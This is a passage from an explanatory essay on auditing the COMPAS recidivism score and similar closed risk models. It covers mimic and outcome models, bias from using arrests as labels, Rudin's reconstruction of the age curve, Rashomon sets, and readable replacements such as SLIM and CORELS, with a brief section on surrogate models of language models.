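| Age | Agree from 20 to 70; scores are low at 18 and 19, where reoffending appears highest; the curves also differ above 70 |
| Race | Scores are too high for Black defendants and too low for white defendants |
| Sex | Scores are too high for women and too low for men |

The mimic model and the outcome model were trained on different targets, but their curves for prior offences are nearly the same. This makes it more likely that the mimic model has captured something real about the scores.

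The finding on sex agrees with the one that Flores and colleagues had reached by a different method.

The finding on race may be consistent with that of Flores and colleagues, who found almost no racial difference in re-arrest among people with the same score. They tested whole scores, whereas a race curve holds the other inputs fixed. If COMPAS gives too little weight to another factor that is more common among Black defendants, the two errors could cancel and leave the total about right for each group. So the race curve is evidence about how COMPAS arrives at its scores, but it doesn't show that Black defendants' scores are too high overall.

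The age findings are the least certain because only 3% of the sample was between 18 and 20, and only 0.5%, or fewer than 35 people, was over 70. Tan and colleagues offer several explanations for the findings without choosing between them. COMPAS may be deliberately simple at extreme ages. It may also lack terms for pairs of inputs. When they allowed such terms in their own model, very young age interacted strongly with sex, the seriousness of the charge and length of stay. A formula without those terms might compensate by giving all very young people lower scores.

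Still, nobody had looked for a problem with age. Tan's *Interpretable Approaches to Detect Bias in Black-Box Models* presents not having to name a suspected bias in advance as the main advantage of interpretable models for audits.

Distill-and-Compare also applies its method to Lending Club, a company that rated loans between individuals. Among loans issued from 2007 to 2011, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more in 2007 and 2008, around the housing crisis, than in later years. This pattern was much weaker in the company's ratings than in the actual defaults, perhaps because the company was slow to update its model.

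### Missing inputs and a loose imitation

Tan and colleagues also devised a test for whether the audit data lack an important input. Suppose COMPAS uses information about drug problems that the audit data don't include. Defendants with serious drug problems would get higher scores than the mimic model predicts, and would also reoffend more often than the outcome model predicts. Both models would therefore make large errors on the same people. The test checks whether the two models' errors are correlated across defendants.

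For COMPAS, the correlation was small but clearly positive, with a 95% interval of 0.10 to 0.13 for the ordinary correlation and similar results for two rank-based measures. The file therefore probably lacks something that COMPAS uses and that helps predict reoffending. For the other three scores, every interval lay at or close to zero.

A result near zero would not have ruled out missing inputs, because the test can detect one only if it both affects the score and predicts the outcome. The test would miss the kind of input an auditor most wants to find, such as a question that raised Black defendants' scores without predicting the outcome. Omitting that question would cause errors in the mimic model but would not affect the outcome model's errors.

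The mimic model reproduced COMPAS's scores only roughly. Its typical error (the root mean squared error) was 2.01 on COMPAS's 10-point scale. If scores were spread evenly from 1 to 10, guessing 5.5 for everybody would give an error of 2.9, so the mimic model would explain only about half the variation. An error of two points is enough to move someone from a low score of 4 to a medium score of 6.

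A more flexible model didn't help. A random forest, which averages many decision trees and is too complex to read, had an error of 2.02. More data didn't help much either. When Tan and colleagues added 3,000 people who had scores but no recorded outcomes, the error fell only to 1.98. When they cut the training data to 1,000 people, it rose only to 2.1. They concluded that missing inputs were a bigger problem than sample size.

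Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, counted how many of the questionnaire items used in the general score were missing from the available data. According to the company's documentation, the score combines age, age at first arrest and three subscales, which draw on 26 questionnaire items. ProPublica's file, supplemented with county court records, contained all four items on criminal involvement but none of the 12 on work and education or the 10 on substance abuse.

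Rudin and colleagues object that an additive model cannot be trusted to recover COMPAS's real curves from a file that lacks some of the answers COMPAS uses, even if COMPAS is additive, as they think it is. Where age correlates with the missing answers, the fitted age curve will partly reflect those answers. For example, 18-year-olds may have had less time to develop a drug problem. Their scores would then be low because of the substance-abuse items, but the mimic model would show this as an effect of age. In Rudin and colleagues' own reconstruction, age contributes most to the scores of the youngest defendants, the opposite of the dip Tan and colleagues found.

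The objection rules out reading the mimic model as COMPAS's formula. It weakens the comparison less, because the outcome model lacks the same 22 answers. A difference between the two race curves is still evidence that the scores depart from recorded reoffending along racial lines. But the curves don't show which question is responsible, which someone trying to repair the score would need to know.

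The auditor's modelling choices also affect the results. In *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) trained new mimic and outcome models on the COMPAS data and found that the fitting method affected the size of an input's effect and sometimes its sign.

One cause is that a model with pair terms can express the same predictions in several ways. Suppose young men get one extra point and nobody else does. A model can put the whole point in the pair term for age and sex, leaving the curve for sex flat. It can also give men half a point more than women, give young people half a point more than older ones, and correct the totals with a smaller pair term. The predictions are identical, but a reader would conclude that sex has an effect of its own only from the second version.

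Lengerich and colleagues address this by moving as much as possible from the pair terms into the single-input curves. This made the fitting methods agree much better, but the strength of the effects still depended on the auditor's assumptions about how common each combination of inputs is.

### When arrests stand in for offending

For this method, Tan describes bias as a systematic difference between the score and the "true outcome". In the COMPAS data, that outcome is an arrest. If arrests misrepresent who offends, the comparison can give the wrong answer even if the mimic model is perfect and no inputs are missing.

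Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and 400 people in each group reoffend. The police patrol group A's neighbourhoods more heavily and arrest 300 of its reoffenders, compared with 200 in group B. An auditor is checking score X, which reproduces the arrest rates, and score Y, which gives both groups the same risk.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 40% | 40% | 0 |
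| Re-arrested | 30% | 20% | 0.54 |
| Score X | 30% | 20% | 0.54 |
| Score Y | 25% | 25% | 0 |

The auditor sees arrests but not offences. For score X, the mimic model and the outcome model both show a gap of 0.54, so the difference is zero and the auditor would pass the score, even though it rates group A as riskier for identical conduct. For score Y, the difference is −0.54, and the auditor would report that the score understates group A's risk. More data would narrow the confidence intervals but would not correct either conclusion.

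This problem weakens the COMPAS finding on race less than it would have weakened a finding of no bias. The scores were higher for Black defendants than their arrests supported. If arrests overstate Black defendants' offending relative to white defendants', the real excess is larger than the one Tan and colleagues measured.

How accurately arrests reflect offending depends on the crime. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) says that the evidence of racial differences in arrests for the same conduct is strongest for drug crimes, and that the limited evidence on violent crime shows no major effect of unequal enforcement. For that reason, some evaluators count only violent re-arrests. But *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) reports that the likelihood of arrest varies with the offender's race for violent crimes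 too.

Since nobody can observe the true rates, Fogliato and colleagues ask how the COMPAS results would change under different assumptions. In one scenario, the records for Black defendants are complete, but another 12% of white defendants reoffended without being caught, which is enough to make the two groups' reoffending rates equal. In ProPublica's original counts, that would be about 294 of 2,454 white defendants. The error rates then depend on which COMPAS labels those 294 people had:

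| | False positive rate | False negative rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, as recorded | 23% | 48% | 59% |
| White, all 294 labelled low | 29% | 60% | 59% |
| White, 294 labelled like others with no recorded reoffence | 23% | 54% | 67% |
| White, all 294 labelled medium or high | 5% | 37% | 94% |
| Black, as recorded | 45% | 28% | 63% |

In every row, white defendants have a lower false positive rate and a higher false negative rate than Black defendants. The base rates are equal in this scenario, so they can no longer explain those gaps. The scenario is extreme because it attributes the whole difference in recorded reoffending to policing, but the data can't show whether the right figure is 12%, 2% or something else.

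Adding inputs to a model can make it worse at predicting offending. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) consider two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed area. That person probably committed fewer offences to get the same record, and so is less likely to offend again, but is more likely to be arrested again. In their simulations, adding the neighbourhood to a model always improved its predictions of arrest, but worsened its predictions of offending when the neighbourhood had little effect on behaviour.

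They prove that leaving an input out improves predictions of the true outcome if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, that input correlates positively with the recorded outcome and negatively with the true one, or the reverse. This version of the result requires the prediction to be linear in that input. An outcome model that included neighbourhood would therefore show higher risk in heavily policed areas, and a score that sensibly ignored neighbourhood would appear to underestimate the risk of people who live there.

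Unequal policing also affects the inputs. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) models two groups that reoffend at the same rate, one of which is watched more closely, and shows how the extra "risk factors" recorded for that group can produce more false alarms in it. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) points out that evaluators often call a tool objective because it gives the same prediction for two people of the same age and gender with the same arrest record. That test assumes that the same record reflects the same conduct.

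*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) recounts how medical researchers exposed this kind of error in a widely used American health score that predicted spending as a stand-in for medical need. The score appeared well calibrated by race for spending, but Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The researchers could see this because they had data on illness as well as cost, whereas courts have no comparable record of undetected crime.

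Past decisions distort outcome records too. Zhang and Coston describe child-welfare models that wrongly rated some cases as low risk because an intervention had worked. An outcome model for COMPAS could underestimate risk in the same way if supervision kept some high-scoring defendants from reoffending.

### Later uses, including language models

Recent work on language models has mostly used parts of the method. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, trained mimic models of GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They asked each language model to estimate kidney function for 20,000 simulated patients from age, sex, race and a blood test, then fitted the standard kidney formula to the answers. An older version of that formula, which medical societies have abandoned, multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients.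 The fitted multipliers were 1.153 for GPT-4, 1.227 for Claude and 1.008 for Gemini.

These multipliers are much easier to interpret than a race coefficient for COMPAS. Han and colleagues wrote the prompts and knew every input, so they could tell that the stated race itself changed the answers.

They did not train an outcome model, but in a separate experiment on heart disease, they checked their mimic models against the records of 357,113 people in the UK Biobank, a British health study. The mimic model of GPT-4 ranked people by risk slightly better than a standard clinical formula. This check measures how good the predictions are overall but can't identify which inputs the language model overweights.

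AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, came closer to the full comparison. They asked three small language models to predict repayment of Lending Club loans and trained a conventional model on the recorded repayments. They then used SHAP, a technique that divides each prediction among its inputs, instead of fitting a mimic model. A high interest rate counted toward default in the language models' predictions but toward repayment in the conventional model's. This may not be an error by the language models, because the conventional model also had the loan's grade, which is closely related to its interest rate. An input's effect can change sign when a model includes another input with much of the same information.

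A mimic model can match a closed model on average and still misestimate the differences between groups. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) used a language model to imitate a closed text classifier. With too few queries, the imitation often got the direction of the gap between groups right but its size badly wrong.

Language models can also audit predictive models. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) had GPT-6 Astra query 32 models that predict stroke patients' outcomes, 24 of which contained a flaw that the researchers had planted. The imitations that GPT-6 Astra built explained, on average, 97.6% of the variation in the models' outputs. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts.

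It also reported many other problems, but 60% of the 1,089 checkable reports failed the test the researchers had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described real but small jumps in a model's predictions, while 15% of all checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model. The imitations had a median of 128 terms, so few people could read one as a whole.

An auditor who had a language model build the outcome model would need to check which target the language model chose. Zhang and Coston asked language models to write prediction code for settings in which past decisions had affected the recorded outcomes. Without guidance, the newer models' code accounted for that effect in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of healthcare responses. When the prompt specified the target, the necessary assumption and the procedure, nearly all the code was correct.

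## Reconstructing COMPAS, and the many models that fit it equally well

Rudin and colleagues objected that Distill-and-Compare lacked many of the questionnaire answers behind COMPAS scores. To get around this, they looked at the people with the lowest score at each age instead of fitting a model to everyone. These people's missing answers had probably added nothing to their scores. Rudin and colleagues used the result to dispute ProPublica's conclusion about race.

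### The lowest score at each age

COMPAS first computes a raw score, which can take any value, and then converts it to a number from 1 to 10 by comparison with a local population. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives an equation for the raw violence score, with the weights left out:

violence score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × (age at first arrest) + w₃ × (history of violence) + w₄ × (vocation and education) + w₅ × (history of noncompliance)

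The last three inputs are subscales, totals that Northpointe computes from groups of questionnaire items. Only the two ages can lower the score. The two ages are the same for someone whose first arrest is the current one. If that person also has the lowest possible value on every subscale, the raw score consists of the age terms alone, and nobody of the same age can score lower.

Rudin and colleagues therefore plotted raw scores against age and traced the lower edge of the cloud of points. Suppose the 30-year-olds in a file have raw scores of −1.86, −1.40, −0.75 and 0.20. The lowest, −1.86, is the part of each score due to age. The other three people score 0.46, 1.11 and 2.06 higher because of their records and answers.

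If the guide's equation were literally correct, the lower edge would be a straight line. It turned out to be a curve that falls steeply among young people and then flattens. Rudin and colleagues approximated it with joined straight segments:

| Age (general score) | Fall per year | Age (violence score) | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 33 | 0.056 | Up to 22 | 0.205 |
| 33 to 50 | 0.033 | 22 to 35 | 0.070 |
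| Over 50 | 0.021 | 35 to 48 | 0.040 |
| | | Over 48 | 0.026 |

So an extra year of age lowers the violence score about eight times as much for a 20-year-old as for a 50-year-old.

This inference depends on several assumptions. The formula must be a sum of separate contributions, and only the age terms can lower the score. For most ages, the data must also include at least one person with no earlier arrest and the lowest value on every subscale. Rudin and colleagues confirmed that some people meet this condition on criminal history, but they had no answers about work, education or drugs with which to check the rest.

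That gap matters most at the youngest ages. Few 18-year-olds have a steady job, for instance. If every 18-year-old in the file got some points from the work and education items, those points would lift the lower edge at 18, and COMPAS would appear to penalise youth more than it does. The violence curve is steepest at these ages. The curves are also based on only 100 people for the general score and 92 for the violence score.

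### What a curve does to a race coefficient

A regression that assumes a straight line will fit a curve like this one poorly. On the reconstructed violence curve, a line through the values at ages 18 and 60 is about 0.6 points too high at age 30. If one racial group has many defendants around 30 and another has more teenagers, a negative race coefficient for the first group can reduce the regression's errors, even if the formula doesn't use race.

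In their 2018 preprint, Rudin and colleagues said that ProPublica had assumed a linear relationship with age. ProPublica had used three age bands, as Rudin and colleagues wrote in the version published in 2020. Their criticism applies better to another 2018 analysis of COMPAS, by Stevenson and Slobogin, which used only linear models.

Broad age bands can also make an effect of age look like an effect of race. ProPublica used a single band for ages 25 to 45, but the reconstructed general score falls by 0.87 points over that range. Rudin and colleagues also found a large race coefficient when they repeated ProPublica's regression on slightly modified data, but they think the crude treatment of age could easily have produced it.

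They also report that a model using only age is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. A model can therefore produce a gap in error rates without using any questions about jobs, neighbourhoods or drugs.

### Predicting what age leaves over

Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve from each person's raw score and tried to predict the remainder from the criminal-history items they had. They used four methods, ranging from linear regression to boosted trees (sums of many small decision trees), and ran each with and without race as an input. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) of each model in raw-score points.

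| Method | General, without race | General, with race | Violence, without race | Violence, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.573 | 0.562 | 0.472 | 0.464 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 | 0.460 | 0.447 |
| Boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.506 | 0.452 | 0.443 |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 | 0.462 | 0.447 |

Every model that used race had a counterpart that did nearly as well without it. Rudin and colleagues hypothesised that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

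Their claim that including race does not improve accuracy is too strong. Including race reduces the error by 2% to 3% in all eight comparisons, and a drop of that size can accompany a noticeable gap between groups. Suppose race adds a constant amount d to one group's scores, and the two groups are equal in size and alike in every other input. A model that ignores race then has an extra mean squared error of d²/4. For boosted trees and the general score, the difference in mean squared error is 0.521² − 0.506² = 0.0154, which gives a d of about 0.25 points. On the reconstructed age curve, a defendant under 33 would have to be four or five years younger to score that much higher. This rough calculation suggests that a "weak" effect of race may still matter for someone near a cut-off.

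The missing inputs are a bigger problem. Criminal history predicted the remainder poorly, so much of it presumably comes from the answers about work, education and drugs that Rudin and colleagues did not have. They reasoned that those answers correlate strongly with race, which would make race a good stand-in for them, but they could not check the correlation without the answers. The missing items could also offset each other. If the work questions raised Black defendants' scores and the drug questions raised white defendants' scores, race would predict little of the total, even though both sets of questions would be proxies for race. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS can verify the hypothesis.

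### Northpointe's reply and the rejoinder

The *Harvard Data Science Review* published the 2020 version with invited commentaries, including one by Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza of Northpointe. Rudin, Wang and Coker quoted and answered that commentary in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020).

Northpointe's main complaint was that Rudin and colleagues had mistaken "a clearly informal description" in its guide for a technical one. It said the guide was for practitioners and that any transformations of the variables were beyond its scope. Rudin and colleagues replied that the guide printed an equation, which practitioners and reporters would naturally take literally. They also noticed that Northpointe seemed to have conceded their main point, since a company that mentions transformations probably transforms age. That is better evidence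 for a curve than the graph was, because Northpointe knows the formula, but it doesn't confirm the particular curve they drew.

Northpointe also objected to the claim that COMPAS is based on 137 variables, as it had when answering a different article in 2018. In the rejoinder, Rudin and colleagues accepted that the violence score uses at most 26 of them. This weakens their argument that COMPAS's long questionnaire makes clerical mistakes almost inevitable. If staff enter 1% of answers wrongly, the chance of at least one mistake is 75% with 137 items but 23% with 26. A mistake in nearly a quarter of assessments would still be serious. Rudin and colleagues had found people in the Broward data with long records and very low scores, including one with 22 arrests and 40 charges who had the lowest possible violence score. They could not tell whether the cause was a typing error, a calculation error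 or the formula working as intended.

To show that their curve captured all of the effect of age on the COMPAS score, Rudin and colleagues subtracted the curve from the score and predicted the remainder with and without age. They found almost no difference. Northpointe objected that age at first arrest was an input both times. Rudin and colleagues replied that they had looked for a dependence on age at first arrest and found none. But current age and age at first arrest are identical for anyone arrested for the first time, so the comparison was a poor test of whether any effect of age was left over.

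Northpointe also said that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had counted charges, and one arrest can lead to several charges. When they switched to arrests, the graph of the general score against criminal history showed a clearer lower edge. Their original finding that COMPAS depends only weakly on criminal history may therefore be partly a result of counting charges. An outsider working from scores has no sure way to notice such a mistake.

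On secrecy, Northpointe said that every agency using its tools already has full access to the variables and the scoring logic. Rudin and colleagues replied that the person being scored does not have this access. They welcomed the company's move towards making the model public under a patent.

Chouldechova's commentary, *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, raised a different doubt, quoted in the rejoinder, that bias from unrepresentative data may be no easier to detect in a simple model than in a closed one. Rudin and colleagues answered that it would be much easier in many real cases, and that ProPublica might never have written its article if everyone had known that COMPAS was a simple function of age and criminal history. Their answer may hold for suspicions about hidden questions, but it doesn't resolve Chouldechova's doubt, because a published formula looks the same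 whether or not the arrests behind it were even-handed.

### Many models, one set of scores

The table of errors contains pairs of models that predict COMPAS about equally well, one with race and one without. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, study all such models together. They choose a kind of model and a reference model that predicts well, and then consider every model of that kind that does nearly as well:

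Rashomon set = all models whose average error ≤ the reference model's average error + ε

Here ε is a small margin that the analyst picks. The name comes from Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter.

Fisher and colleagues measure how much one model uses an input by shuffling that input's values among the people in the dataset and leaving everything else unchanged. Each person then has somebody else's value, so the input no longer carries any information about that person's score.

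model reliance = average error after shuffling ÷ average error before shuffling

A model reliance of 1 means that shuffling doesn't change the error, and 2 means that shuffling doubles it. **Model class reliance** is the range from the lowest to the highest model reliance in the Rashomon set.

For example, take 800 invented defendants and a closed score that gives 7 to the 400 with a drug problem and 3 to the rest. The auditor's file has no information on drugs. It does show that 300 of the 400 people with a drug problem are under 25, compared with 100 of the 400 without one. By coincidence, the same numbers apply to membership of group A. The auditor considers only models with a single yes-or-no input, and two of them tie for the best fit:

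| Mimic model | Average squared error | After shuffling group | Reliance on group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 if under 25, otherwise 4 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 6 if in group A, otherwise 4 | 3 | 5 | 1.67 |

For the second row, the group model is off by 1 point for 600 people and by 3 points for 200 before shuffling, so its average squared error is (600 × 1 + 200 × 9) / 800 = 3. After shuffling, it is off by 1 point for about half the people and by 3 points for the other half, so the error rises to 5. The age model does not use group, so shuffling group does not change its error. The model class reliance for group therefore ranges from 1.00 to 1.67.

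The closed score in this example uses neither age nor group, but an auditor who fit the group model could easily conclude from its accuracy that the score uses group. An accurate mimic model that uses race therefore does not prove that the original uses race. The original may also use race when an accurate mimic model ignores it. If the closed score did add points for being in group A, and most people in group A were under 25, the age model could still reproduce most of the scores. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) also points out that models with similar predictions can differ in whether they use protected attributes.

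### The range for COMPAS

Fisher and colleagues applied this to the COMPAS violence scores of 3,373 Black and white defendants in Broward County. They used a model flexible enough to represent curves and combinations of inputs, and set the margin ε at 10% of the error they expected from a well-fitted model. They then shuffled the inputs in two groups.

| Inputs shuffled together | Reference model | Range across the Rashomon set | 95% interval for the range |
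|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, prior offences and felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Some accurate imitations of the violence score do not use race or sex. Among those that do, shuffling both inputs raises the error by at most 56%. But every accurate imitation relies on age, prior offences and the type of charge. Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex play at most a modest role in the score, and possibly none.

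They also refitted their model without race and sex, and its error on new people fell slightly, to 0.94 times what it had been. A refitted model can rely more on the other inputs, so refitting tests whether an accurate model needs race and sex, while shuffling tests how much a particular model uses them. An auditor who only refitted could miss a model that uses race heavily but doesn't need to.

To apply the range to COMPAS itself, Fisher and colleagues have to assume that at least one accurate model of their chosen kind relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on unmeasured proxies for them. In simulations where they knew the true answer, their intervals were reliable when the chosen kind of model was moderately wrong but not when it was badly wrong, and nobody outside Northpointe can tell how wrong it is for COMPAS.

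The figures also combine race and sex, so they do not show how much is due to race alone. Shuffling race leaves prior offences unchanged, so any racial difference that enters the score through criminal records counts towards the second row of the table. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that past misdemeanour convictions can be both a reasonable predictor and a proxy for race, because police make arrests for minor offences unevenly.

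An average over all defendants can also hide differences between them. *Technical Report* (2026), a causal analysis of COMPAS data, found that race explained more among older defendants and sex explained more among younger ones.

Finding the extremes of a Rashomon set can be hard, and Fisher and colleagues left it as an open problem for complex models such as neural networks. With small decision trees, a program can list the near-best models in order. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) did this for several datasets, including COMPAS, and found that the best 100 trees gave much the same results as the best 10,000 about which inputs matter.

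### Rudin's case against explaining closed models

Rudin thinks courts should not rely on imitations of closed models. If an imitation were perfect, nobody would need the closed model. An imperfect imitation gets some people's scores wrong, and a defendant cannot know whether his is one of them. Even when the imitation gives the right score, it may calculate it differently from the original.

Rudin adds two practical objections. First, judges often know things that are not in the database, and they can't sensibly adjust a score for them without knowing what the score already includes. COMPAS, for example, does not account for the seriousness of the current offence, and she suspects that many judges don't realise this. A judge who assumes it does might give a serious charge too little weight. Second, anyone looking for errors now has to check two models instead of one.

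Rudin disputes the usual defense of closed models, that complex models predict better. She argues that when data are limited, many different models predict about equally well, and that the larger and more varied this set (the Rashomon set) is, the more likely it is to contain a model people can read. She offers this as a plausible argument, not a proof, and cites as evidence that very different methods often reach similar accuracy on the same data.

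This is a strong argument to put to a legislature or court choosing a score. It is less useful to a journalist or defence lawyer, who cannot replace a score already in use and may have only its outputs to work with. For them, a mimic model can suggest what to investigate. Rudin allows for this use when she suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. If Black defendants get higher scores than white defendants of the same age and record, that is a fact about the scores, however the formula produces it, and a good reason to ask the company which inputs are responsible.

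Rudin and colleagues started their reconstruction from the COMPAS scores and found a pattern that the guide's equation could not produce. When they published it, Northpointe's answer suggested that the guide had left something out. The reconstruction also disagrees with Distill-and-Compare about the youngest defendants. That disagreement is worth investigating, and anyone with access to the formula could settle it quickly.

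Model class reliance helps an auditor decide what to investigate. If every accurate imitation relied on race, no other recorded input could take its place, and the auditor would have a strong reason to look for a hidden proxy. For the COMPAS violence score, the range for race and sex starts at 1.00, so the case for a hidden proxy is weaker. Even a range entirely above 1 would not prove that the formula uses race, since a missing input correlated with race could have the same effect.

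Leads are also better grounds for starting an inquiry than for ending one. Because many imitations fit about equally well, someone with a stake in the outcome can choose one that makes the closed model look fair. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of more than 300 publications, concludes that after-the-fact explanations cannot certify that a model treats groups fairly.

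Rudin would rather change what companies may sell, so that nobody needs to imitate their models. She thinks, based on its documentation, that COMPAS would be readable if Northpointe published it, but a company can't easily charge for a formula that anyone can copy. She suggests that governments could forbid closed models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable one performs equally well. A milder rule would require anyone introducing a closed model to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

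## Rule lists and points tables built to replace closed scores

Rudin's milder rule works only if someone has searched properly for readable alternatives. An agency that tries one short points table and finds it inaccurate may just have picked a bad one. With twenty yes-or-no facts, each worth a whole number of points from −5 to 5, there are 11²⁰ possible tables, or about 670 billion billion. Two methods, SLIM for points tables and CORELS for rule lists, look for the best candidate without checking every one.

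### SLIM: the best table of whole-number points

SLIM stands for Supersparse Linear Integer Model. It looks for a table that makes few mistakes and has few lines. Ustun, Tracà and Rudin (2013), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Interpretable Classification*, combine the two aims in one quantity to minimise, which in its basic form is

(1/N) × Σ 1[ŷ ≠ y] + C × (number of inputs with non-zero points)

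The first part is the share of the N people for whom the table's prediction, ŷ, differs from what the person did, y. The bracket equals 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The second part adds a penalty, C, for each input the table uses. The points must be whole numbers within a range the designer sets.

Suppose a table with five inputs misclassifies 33% of people and a table with three inputs misclassifies 34%. If C is 0.01, the error rate plus C for each input is 0.38 for the longer table and 0.37 for the shorter one, so SLIM selects the shorter table. If C is 0.002, the totals are 0.340 and 0.346, and SLIM selects the longer one. In choosing C, the designer therefore has to state how much accuracy to give up for a shorter table.

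A common shortcut is to fit an ordinary regression and round its coefficients, which can badly distort its predictions. Suppose a regression predicts reoffending when 0.4a + 0.4b + 0.4c + 1.2d ≥ 1, where each letter is a yes-or-no fact. Someone with only a, b and c totals 1.2, so the regression predicts that they will reoffend. After rounding, the first three weights are zero and only d counts, so the same person is predicted not to reoffend. SLIM avoids this because it searches among whole-number tables from the start. In *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems*, Ustun and Rudin (2015) argue that approximations meant to speed up the computation make models less accurate and longer than necessary, and that optimisation software has removed the need for such approximations on many datasets.

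### CORELS: the best short list of rules

CORELS (Certifiably Optimal RulE ListS) does a similar job for rule lists. It minimises

(share of people misclassified) + c × (number of rules)

where c is the penalty for each extra rule. The search starts from an empty list and adds one rule at a time. Because the first rule that applies to a person settles the prediction, adding rules further down can't undo a mistake already made higher up. So CORELS can calculate the lowest total that any extension of an unfinished list could reach. If c is 0.01 and an unfinished list of two rules already misclassifies 35% of the sample, no extension can score below 0.35 + 0.02 = 0.37. If CORELS has already found a complete list that scores 0.36, it discards the unfinished one along with everything that could grow from it. It also recognises when two unfinished lists contain the same rules in a different order,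 and keeps only the more accurate order.

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) reports that, on several public datasets, CORELS generally found the best rule list within seconds and proved it was the best within about ten minutes. The proof covers only the training data and the conditions the designer supplied. A different list might do better on new people, and a condition nobody thought of might have helped.

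For ProPublica's Broward County data, CORELS found this list for predicting re-arrest within two years:

1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict re-arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict re-arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict re-arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no re-arrest.

Here it is applied to three invented defendants:

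| Defendant | Line that applies | Prediction | A change that would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 19, no prior offences | 1 | Re-arrest | Being a woman |
| Woman of 22, two prior offences | 2 | Re-arrest | Being 24 |
| Man of 45, three prior offences | 4 | No re-arrest | A fourth prior offence |

Anyone can do this in a few seconds, and can also find things to object to. The first rule uses sex, a protected attribute. The list also treats young women oddly. It predicts no re-arrest for a woman of 20 with three prior offences, because the first rule covers only men and the second starts at 21, but it predicts re-arrest for a woman of 22 with two. There were presumably too few such 20-year-olds in Broward to justify the penalty for an extra rule. The list is still optimal by the measure that CORELS uses, which shows that optimizing this measure doesn't ensure that similar people are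 treated alike. A closed model could contain the same oddity without anyone noticing.

Angelino and colleagues also warn against using these lists to make policy. One reason is that CORELS gives equal weight to wrongly predicting a re-arrest and failing to predict one, while a court may well consider one mistake worse than the other.

### How accurate the replacements are

Angelino and colleagues report that their rule lists are about as accurate as COMPAS on the Broward data, and as accurate as random forests. They therefore doubt that courts need a closed model to predict recidivism.

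In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid made the same point with an even smaller model in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*. Their linear model used two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, and predicted re-arrest correctly for about 67% of defendants in ProPublica's file, compared with about 65% for COMPAS. In response, equivant said that COMPAS does not use all 137 questions to predict risk, and presented the result as further confirmation that COMPAS predicts well. The correction was fair, but it doesn't explain why a buyer should pay for COMPAS's predictions if two facts from a court file predict re-arrest as well.

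Accuracy can make every model look better than it is. In Barenstein's corrected version of the file, 36% of defendants reoffended within two years, so a rule that predicted no re-arrests would be right 64% of the time. The AUC avoids this problem because such a rule scores only 0.5.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2020) made the broadest comparison of this kind in their paper *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning*. They credit Jiaming Zeng, Berk Ustun and Cynthia Rudin with first using SLIM-type optimisation to predict recidivism, in 2017. Zeng and her co-authors used records of people leaving prison in 1994 and found that SLIM's tables were about as accurate as closed machine-learning models on many prediction problems. But they did not test the tables against a score that courts were using, and the tables gave yes-or-no answers instead of probabilities.

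Wang and colleagues addressed both limitations. They used records of 1,954 people in Broward County and 250,778 in Kentucky to predict six kinds of reoffending within six months and within two years. In Kentucky they counted a new charge only if it led to a conviction, partly because predicting arrests ties a model more closely to policing. The Broward data did not include convictions for later charges, so they counted any new charge there.

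Their readable models vary a lot in size. RiskSLIM is a successor to SLIM whose points convert to a probability. The Explainable Boosting Machine is an additive model with some pair terms, much like the models in Distill-and-Compare, and it may need a graph for every input. "Additive stumps" build each input's curve out of steps, such as one at age 31, and use at most 15 inputs. The two official scores in the comparison were COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a public points table for pretrial decisions. These are the AUCs for reoffending of any kind within two years:

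| Model | Broward County | Kentucky |
|---|---|---|
| Best model counted as unreadable | 0.670 | 0.759 |
| Explainable Boosting Machine | 0.664 | 0.751 |
| Additive stumps | 0.651 | 0.748 |
| Small decision tree | 0.613 | 0.746 |
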